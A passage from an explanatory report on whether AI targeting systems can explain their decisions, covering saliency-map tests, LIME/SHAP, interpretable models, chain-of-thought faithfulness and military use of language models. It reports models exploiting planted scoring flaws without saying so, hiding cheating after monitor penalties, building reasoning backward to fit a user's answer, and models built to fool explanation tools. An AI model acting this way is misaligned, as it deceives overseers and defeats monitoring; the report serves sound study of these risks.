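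### Counterfactuals and concepts

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "with a row of windows along the side, the label would have been bus". People find this form natural, and anyone can check it by making the change and running the recogniser again. Choosing the change is difficult because the smallest change to the pixels that alters the label is usually an adversarial example, which explains nothing to a person. Engineers therefore restrict the search to realistic changes, often with a second model that generates images. The explanation then depends on the images that model can generate.

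Heat maps show which parts of an image affected the score, but not which properties of those parts mattered. A highlighted wheel could matter because of its shape, its heat or the mud on it. Concept-based methods test whether a chosen property, such as a canvas cover, affects the score. An engineer collects some images with canvas covers and some without, records the activity of one layer for both groups, and finds the direction in that layer's values that best separates them. The engineer then calculates how the truck score changes when the values move in that direction. This tests only the concepts that someone thought of, so an engineer who didn't already suspect that the recogniser relied on muddy tracks would not discover it this way.

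Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts in advance. An encoder turns the activity of one layer, a list of numbers $x$, into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from the nonzero entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and sparse codes, in the hope that each entry will come to stand for one thing, such as wheels. Early versions penalised the sum of the entries, which also suppressed weak features. Newer ones keep only the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero.

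Researchers developed these autoencoders for language models and have since applied them to vision. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the resulting features are better for interpreting and controlling the model than its raw features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) stresses that each feature gives researchers a hypothesis they can test by changing the feature's value and observing how the model responds. If suppressing a supposed "wheel" feature leaves the truck score unchanged, the "truck" label did not depend on that feature.

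The usual measures of success are less demanding. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) relies mainly on a score for how similar the images that most strongly activate a feature are to one another. A feature that responds to trucks on muddy tracks could score very well, but the score would not show whether it represented the truck or the mud. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* criticises descriptions based on such images because they rely on the same kind of correlation. Its method starts from a blank image, which removes the misleading scenery, but the language model can still describe the feature wrongly. An autoencoder also leaves part of the layer's activity unexplained, because it never rebuilds $x$ perfectly. A weapon's recogniser would need an autoencoder trained on its own activity.

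### Whether a map depends on the model at all

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement for heat maps. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ordinary photographs with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps after each stage with the originals. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could memorise the images but not learn what the classes looked like.

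Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it calculates the gradients, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. In the submarine scenario, an edge detector would probably have highlighted the harpoon too, because a thin, dark object against the sky has sharp edges.

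With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several layers of the network had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survived because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image shows through whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people cannot judge these maps by eye.

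Later researchers have confirmed part of this and qualified the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights. It also suggested that random weights may simply make the gradients noisier, which would make a changed map weaker evidence than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed on these images, so whether a method fails can depend on the test task.

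A method can pass this check and still highlight the wrong things. To test faithfulness more closely, researchers remove pixels in order of their supposed importance and measure how fast the score falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* reports this test on 200 test images. Removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave the predicted sign an average probability of 0.081 over the whole process, compared with 0.211 for random order. Restoring pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an average of 0.888, compared with 0.605 for random order. So the highlighted regions contained evidence that the network used, at least for a hand that takes up much of the picture.

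Removal tests share the filler problem of Shapley values, and the score may fall only because an image with missing patches is unfamiliar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results also depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them and whether the researchers track the predicted class or the true one. It describes an earlier benchmark that avoided unfamiliar images by retraining the network after each removal. Several popular methods did hardly better than a random ranking on that benchmark. But, as in Shaya's background-only experiments, retraining shows which pixels contain information, not which ones the original network used.

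Newer methods do better on these tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to rank the parts of an image by importance, and reports that it matches or beats leading methods on removal tests. It averages over black, blurred and average-coloured fillers, so the result depends less on any one of them, but none produces a natural-looking image.

### When methods disagree

An engineer who doubts one explanation might ask for another, but the two may disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six post-hoc methods to models for tables, text and images and compared the resulting rankings of features. For a standard network trained on photographs, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad,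 which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image.

The agreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker support than it looks, because both methods blank out the same large regions and fit a simple formula to the results, so they could share an error. The disagreement between the gradient methods does not prove that one of them is wrong, because they measure different things. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, while Integrated Gradients measures how much of the present score comes from each pixel. Suppose a model computes its score by adding 0.5 times the brightness of one pixel to 0.1 times the brightness of another, and their values are 10 and 200. The gradient ranks the first pixel higher because its weight is larger. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline ranks the second higher because it contributes 20 to the score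 and the first contributes 5.

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their work. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate online study, participants either settled such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. An investigator would then have fewer contradictions to resolve, but the methods could all agree and still be wrong.

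### Explanations made to mislead

A supplier who wants a model to pass review has a motive to make its explanations look harmless. Slack and colleagues showed that this is possible with LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered copies of the input, which look different from real data, so Slack and colleagues built models with a detector that told the two apart. The detector sent real cases to a part of the model that decided purely by race or sex, and altered copies to a part that used only a harmless feature. As a result, the explanations mostly described the harmless part.

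On the records of 6,172 criminal defendants, the hidden model used only race, but LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every person in the test set. SHAP did so for 84 per cent of them, and for 67 per cent when the harmless part used two features. The disguise was also imperfect on real cases, where the version built to deceive SHAP matched the hidden model's decisions 75 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the data.

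These experiments used tables of data, not images, but a similar trick could plausibly work against an image recogniser because a photograph with parts greyed out is probably easy to tell from an unaltered one. A reviewer might find the detector by inspecting the whole program, but may have no chance of finding it if they can only submit images and read the explanations. Researchers are still working on defences, such as the one proposed in *SHLIME* (2025).

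An enemy could also attack the explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites studies in which imperceptible changes to an image altered its saliency map. In the harpoon scenario, a crew that trusted the map could then be deceived about both the label and the reason for it.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better engineering might remove some of these weaknesses, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to a whole class of methods. The limit applies when people use an attribution to predict how the model would behave if a feature changed a little, such as whether the truck score would change if the ground were slightly brighter.

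The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score. Linearity means that if a model's score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its term were the whole model.

A model with one feature shows why this is a problem. Suppose the score is 0.1 when a patch of ground is black and 0.9 at its actual brightness of 0.6. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.8, whatever the score does in between. As brightness passes 0.6, the score may be rising in one model, flat in another and falling in a third. All three models get the same attribution, so it doesn't show how a slightly brighter patch would change the score.

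Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. A black baseline normally meets this condition. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. One can then fix how a model behaves near the actual image and adjust its behaviour far away until the attribution takes any desired value.

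To state the result, they treat the user as someone running a test. Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports no dependence. Both are worst-case figures over all the models in the family. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, giving 0.5 for both. The theorem shows that a user without further knowledge of the model has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. It does not show that SHAP miscalculates Shapley values or that its attributions mislead in every case. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients if the change in question is small enough.

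Training might still tend to produce networks for which attributions work well, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show if the score was sensitive to an individual feature and if raising that feature would raise the score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets. However, the image experiments tested single pixels in small pictures, and single pixels usually matter very little. The results therefore do not show that attributions for large regions, like those of Li and colleagues, are equally uninformative.

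Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the scores. For ten pixels and a model whose score cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of dependences with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing every pixel of an image this way is impractical, but testing one region to answer a specific question is manageable. To find out whether the harpoon raised the military score, an engineer could paint it out in several ways, replace it with a mast or a fishing rod, and run the recogniser on each version. This needs time and a specific suspicion, so it suits designers and investigators better than operators.

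Other theorems concern the problems that correlated features cause. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are correlated, no feature ranking for a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry the same information, one trained model may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate one on the second, so a faithful ranking can change when engineers retrain the model. The preprint's experiments use models built from decision trees, not image recognisers, but images also contain strongly correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels or a vehicle and its shadow. Grouping correlated features makes an explanation more dependable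 but less detailed.

### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that engineers should build interpretable models from the start. If a simple explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, with no warning of which ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around tasks such as sorting handwriting and placing advertisements, where a few errors do little harm. It also objects that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

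An interpretable model for a table with seven columns can be a short list of rules, but no such list will identify a truck from 16,384 brightness values. Interpretable image models therefore need a way to get from pixels to parts that people can name.

Prototype networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. An ordinary network first turns the image into a coarse grid, commonly 7 by 7 cells, with a list of feature values for each cell. The model also stores prototypes, each the list of values from one patch of a training image. It measures the distance between every prototype and every cell, converts the distances into similarity scores, multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds them up for each class. A softmax function then turns the totals into percentages.

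*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example of such an explanation, in which a bird is classified as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of particular sparrows in the training set. For the drone, the model could show the operator a wheel from the image beside a wheel from a training image of a military truck, along with the number of points the match added. Unlike a heat map, this comparison is a step in the model's calculation.

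Comparing image patches with prototypes makes only the last part of the model readable. An opaque network still computes the values being compared, and two patches with similar values may not look alike to a person, or may match because both show mud rather than because both show wheels. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a method for explaining the prototypes, so a model meant to be interpretable still needs a post-hoc explanation. The displayed patch is also approximate. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the software enlarges a 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide.

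Researchers have recently tried to repair these designs. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that prototypes tend to be repetitive, so a model might list the same wheel five times. They group features from large general-purpose vision models to obtain distinct parts for each class. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents another interpretable design. Its maps change substantially when its weights are randomised, which is the minimum that Adebayo and colleagues asked for.

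The standard objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues say post-hoc methods exist because complex models are more accurate. Rudin and others who favour interpretable models dispute that the loss is inevitable. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined rival some of the best opaque models. However, combining models also gives a person more comparisons to read. Accuracy on clear photographs of birds is also weak evidence of accuracy on small vehicles in radar or thermal images, where parts such as wheels may cover only a few pixels or not be visible. If an interpretable recogniser mistook more buses for trucks, an army would have to weigh those errors against the ones engineers found because they could read the model.

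Concept bottleneck models use named concepts in place of stored patches. One network estimates whether each concept on a fixed list, such as "six wheels", "canvas cover" and "side windows", is present in the image. A second, much simpler model computes the label from those estimates alone. A person can read the list, notice that "side windows" is wrongly at zero, correct it and see whether the label changes. To train such a model, people must choose a list of concepts that is sufficient to tell the classes apart and mark those concepts in thousands of images.

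The estimates can also carry information beyond the concepts they name, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, if military trucks in the training images mostly stand on sand, the network may learn, while the two parts train together, to give "canvas cover" a value of 0.90 on sand and 0.80 on grass. The simple model may then learn to treat the higher value as evidence of a military truck. Someone reading the list would see a canvas cover in both cases and have no reason to suspect that the ground affected the label. Engineers can force each concept to a plain yes or no, which leaves much less room for hidden information. However, the model can then no longer distinguish a clear canvas cover from a doubtful one, and the network may still have learned to recognise canvas covers by the sand.

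## Whether language models can report their own reasons

With heat maps, prototypes and concept lists, a person still has to work out the recogniser's reason. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, seem to make this unnecessary, because anyone can ask one why it recommended a target and get an answer in ordinary sentences. Armed forces were using such models by 2026, though their exact uses are often hard to establish.

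### Where language models have entered military work

The strongest evidence comes from people who supply or run the systems. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

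Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*, a Turkish news report, records two official statements about that war. On 11 March Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said those forces were using advanced AI tools to sift large amounts of information. On 15 June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said under oath in a court case that Grok, a language model, was running within the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, which combines intelligence and supports command. Stanley said these systems had enabled US forces to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. It is not clear whether Grok proposed targets, summarised reports or did something else.

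Claude's part in the war is less certain. The Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon had used Claude and Maven to plan strikes. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces also used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. At the United Nations Security Council on 24 November, Iran's representative alleged that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify and prioritise targets and to supply coordinates. Iran is a party to the war, and according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), he based the allegation on published reports, so it adds no independent evidence.

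The worst disputed case is the US strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that more than 150 people died, most of them children. It also cites a Bloomberg report that some US personnel had relied too heavily on Maven's AI, and Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault. None of these accounts shows that a language model picked the school.

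The evaluation company Vals later gave several language models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model, although the photographs showed a wall between the school and the adjacent military compound. The test shows that a current model can make the kind of error that investigators would want explained, but it does not connect any model to the real strike.

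Some people who study the war think the role of AI has been exaggerated. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran. Outsiders have little means of checking either view. Hehir (2026), a campaigner for binding rules on autonomous weapons, reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, and replied that it could not determine whether the strikes had used AI.

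### How a model writes its reasons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, as it does in a recogniser. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

If someone asks for a reason after the model has answered, the model produces it in the same way, as a likely continuation of the conversation, so the stated reason cannot have influenced the answer. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a further Vals experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 helped to identify six people, including two small children, in synthetic drone images. Simulated explosives then struck them. The model afterwards wrote that "my answers appear to be serving as the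 confirmation step before strikes on people". This described the test accurately but did not explain why the model had picked out those six people.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Developers originally got models to do this by asking them to. They now train "reasoning models" to do it with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards attempts that end in a correct answer and adjusts the weights to make such attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, the training does not reward the model for writing steps that accurately describe how it reached that answer.

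With $q$ for the prompt, $r$ for the written reasoning and $a$ for the answer, the probability of a particular output is

$$P(r, a \mid q) = P(r \mid q)\; P(a \mid q, r)$$

The last factor depends on both the reasoning and the prompt, so the written steps can affect the answer, but the model can also draw on the prompt directly. If the prompt contains an old target list on which a building appears as a barracks, the model could write three paragraphs about vehicle tracks and antennas, never mention the list, and still take its answer from it.

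### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot directly check a model's written reason for an answer against the true one, so they plant a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the model switches 200 answers and mentions the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 25 per cent. Some answers would have changed by chance, so careful studies correct for this by counting how often the model switches to options that the hint did not favour.

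In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy on 13 sets of reasoning problems by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

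Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata, and a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. Both mentioned them less often on the harder of two question sets. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

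The same researchers tested whether more reinforcement learning would increase faithfulness. It rose at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one question set and 20 per cent on the other. In a separate experiment, they trained models in six environments where a planted flaw in the scoring gave full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases. In five of the six environments, they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who read only their reasoning would have missed nearly every case there.

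Planted hints are artificial, and models contradict themselves much less often without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that argues for "yes" both times has written at least one argument to fit its answer. They found such contradictions in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The test detects only contradictions, so a model that consistently relied on a cue it didn't mention would pass.

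In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiments with harder hints that a model had to decode over several steps. When a model could not use a hint without writing out the steps, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. All these percentages come from models from 2025 or earlier and do not apply to the models that an army could obtain in late 2026.

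### What happened inside the model

Hint experiments can show that a reason is missing from the text, but not how the model computed its answer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to follow that computation. It is related to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use on image models. Researchers train a substitute for part of the network in which only a few features are active at a time. For a single prompt, they graph how these features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to the answer. Then they suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

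*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph contained no such procedure. The model had learned to add from one part of its training and to describe addition from another, and nothing had forced the two to match.

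In a second, more worrying case from the same work, the researchers gave the model a calculation with a cosine that it could not work out, and told it that a user had got the answer 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but according to the graph it had worked backwards from the 4 and chosen an intermediate value that would lead there. An intelligence officer who tells a model which building he suspects could likewise get back a chain of evidence that the model had built to fit his suspicion.

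Circuit tracing is far from a general check on such reports. The researchers say they obtained a satisfying account for about a quarter of the short prompts they tried. The substitute network chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, so the graphs need to be confirmed by experiment. Each graph also takes an expert hours of work, so the method could be useful to investigators long before it is useful to operators.

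A model's ability to report its reasons also depends on which of its internal representations are verbalizable, meaning that the model can put them into words. Gurnee and colleagues examined verbalizable representations in a July 2026 study. If a factor affects a recommendation but is not verbalizable, asking the model about it directly will not reveal it.

### Written reasoning as a partial window

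Many researchers who accept these findings still want to keep written reasoning and read it. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose many signatories include staff of competing AI companies. Monitorability is how well a human or machine reader can tell from the text what a model is doing or about to do. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a text can omit much of the calculation and still reveal a plan.

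Their main argument concerns the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. While a transformer computes one token, information passes through a fixed number of layers and cannot return to an earlier one. A calculation with more successive steps than the network has layers must therefore use the written tokens as working memory, which the model reads again from the bottom layer. This fits METR's result and explains why simple hints are such a severe test, since a model can use them without writing anything down. For the same reason, a model that plans a strike in twenty dependent steps would probably leave readable traces, while one that labels a building from a photograph in a single step might leave none.

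Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. Longer reinforcement learning could make the text less readable, and new designs could let models reason in internal numbers without any text. Developers can also make the text less informative by training a model to write more acceptable reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model eventually stopped writing about it but kept cheating. An army that trained a model to write only reasons its lawyers approved of might likewise get a model that acts on other reasons without writing them down.

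Researchers disagree about how quickly models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning at the scale then used had not noticeably reduced monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessors. A buyer could not assume that test results from last year's model applied to this year's.

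### Agents that interpret the order

Besides answering a person's questions, a language model can work as an agent, connected to tools such as databases, search functions or drones. An agent plans a series of steps, carries them out, checks the results and repeats this until it marks the task as complete. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy promoting agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result.

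Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that some of these agents are incompatible with human control, even if a person approves every strike. The argument concerns data fusion, in which software combines video, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture. Older systems look for things that someone specified in advance, but a commander could tell an agent in plain language that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask which. The agent would then decide which cameras to redirect, which conflicting reports to trust, and how sure it needed to be before it consulted a person.

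Davidovic attributes this to four features. The agent can gather evidence on its own initiative, without returning to the operator. It interprets what instructions and reports mean. It pursues goals, breaking the commander's intention into smaller aims and reordering them as conditions change. It also has memory, which alters the context, so it may treat two situations differently even when they look identical to an observer. Even a fixed rule about when to ask for approval may depend on how the language model interprets the rule.

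The paper then requires that, at a minimum, human judgement be a key part of the explanation of why a target was struck. It compares the person who approves a strike to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the charge, but what the officer included and left out explains why it was brought. On this view, a commander who reasons well about evidence that an agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

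Davidovic argues that even if people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, their intentions at that stage are too remote to explain a particular strike. Davidovic considers live supervision little better, because the agent makes so many small decisions that a supervisor would need another AI system to follow them.

Commanders have always depended on what their staff chose to show them, but a commander can question a human intelligence officer about what the officer left out, and a court can hold the officer responsible. Questioning an agent is useful only if its self-reports are reliable, and the evidence that they are is poor for the kind of omission in the prosecutor example. If there were time to review the original recordings, they would help a commander more than the agent's account of them.

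The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. There is no public evidence, for instance, that Lattice, the Anduril battle-management software that serves as the paper's model, has a language-model agent at its centre. The argument also does not cover every military use of AI, and Davidovic thinks human engagement can reduce the risks of image recognisers that identify targets. Davidovic rejects a ban on fusion agents as unrealistic and recommends stricter testing and control rules that no language model interprets.

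The neuroscientist Uri Maoz reached a similar conclusion about human approval in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, published in MIT Technology Review's Italian edition in April 2026 (Maoz, 2026). He calls it an illusion to think that people can intervene in a war run by AI whose inner workings they do not fully understand. He describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what the person overseeing it means to happen. For example, a commander might approve an attack on a convoy to stop an ammunition delivery, while the system chose that convoy because its wreckage would block a bridge that ambulances also need. The recommendation on the screen would be the same whichever reason lay behind it, so the commander would have approved something he did not intend.

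*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, proposes in its title to judge systems by their behaviour. It describes the Minab strike as close to the scenario Maoz warned of, but the example fits badly. The reply reports that a preliminary US military investigation blamed outdated intelligence about the school. If that is right, the system and its users may have shared both the intention and a false belief. A faithful explanation would have helped only if it had named the old record and its date, so that someone could check it.

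### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most public dispute about language models in weapons concerned reliability more than explanation. In the February statement, Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He says they may prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails do not exist. Anthropic therefore refused to permit this use, and it also refused to permit mass domestic surveillance. It offered to work with the Department on reliability research, but Amodei says the Department did not accept.

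The Department's own rules do not prohibit such weapons either. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level depends on the case. The Department did reject a limit set by a supplier. According to Amodei, it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models.

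The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic maintains that its only concerns were the two exceptions and that operational decisions belong to the military (Amodei, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). Michael has also said that "you can't give models the control over humans" (quoted in Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026), so the disagreement is partly about who sets the limit.

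In March the Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which barred its products from defence contracts. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Department feared that people could die if the model refused an order during an operation. Anthropic had warned of a different risk, that its model might act wrongly without a person in control.

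Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider. By then the Department had moved 90 per cent of its classified work elsewhere, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The systems replacing Anthropic's are also language models. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the Department had agreed by 1 May to use systems from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified networks.

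## What reaches the operator: display, radio link and time

An explanation can help an operator during an attack only if the operator can take it in and still has time to act on it. The display reduces sensor data and scores to a symbol, a box or a number. The radio link between the weapon and the operator may be slow, jammed or absent, and the operator may have only seconds to decide. These limits apply even to a perfectly faithful explanation.

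### What an interface has to convey

An interface is the hardware and software through which a person monitors and controls a machine, such as a screen with a panel of buttons. According to *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR, interfaces support human control by letting operators follow what a system is doing and deactivate or override it if it does not perform as expected. If the weapon is far away, the operator also depends on the interface for a view of its surroundings.

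Operators need what psychologists call situation awareness. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army report on an air-defence system, Hawley (2007) gives the usual definition: a person perceives the things around them, understands what they mean, and predicts what they will do next. In the earlier drone example, the operator would have to notice a vehicle, understand that it was a bus, and expect it to stop in the next village. A box labelled "military truck, 84%" gives the operator a ready-made but wrong understanding of what the vehicle is.

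The operator cannot tell from this box which label came second or how old the picture is. Engineers could add both to the screen, along with a heat map, but the operator would then have more to read. Puscas considers such explanation dashboards important but warns that they complicate the interaction and can compromise human control. For an interface to work, its users must also be adequately trained and able to achieve their goals with it. Puscas expects both to become harder to ensure as weapons use more machine learning.

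### What a confidence figure leaves out

The most important missing fact is often the base rate, the share of all vehicles in the area that are targets. A heat map of a single image cannot show it.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles use a road and 1 per cent of them are targets. The recogniser flags 90 per cent of the targets and 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 targets, but also 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Only 90 of the 585 flagged vehicles are targets, or about 15 per cent:

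$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

The same recogniser looks much better where targets are common.

| Share of vehicles that are targets | Correct flags per 10,000 vehicles | False flags per 10,000 vehicles | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
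| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The confidence score can mislead in the same way. Suppose engineers calibrated the recogniser on test images, half of which showed targets. Among test vehicles with a score of 0.9, targets outnumbered other vehicles nine to one. Among all vehicles on the road, however, other vehicles outnumber targets 99 to one. If nothing else changes, the ratio of targets to other vehicles at that score becomes 9 to 99, so only about 8 per cent of those vehicles are targets, while the screen still shows 90 per cent.

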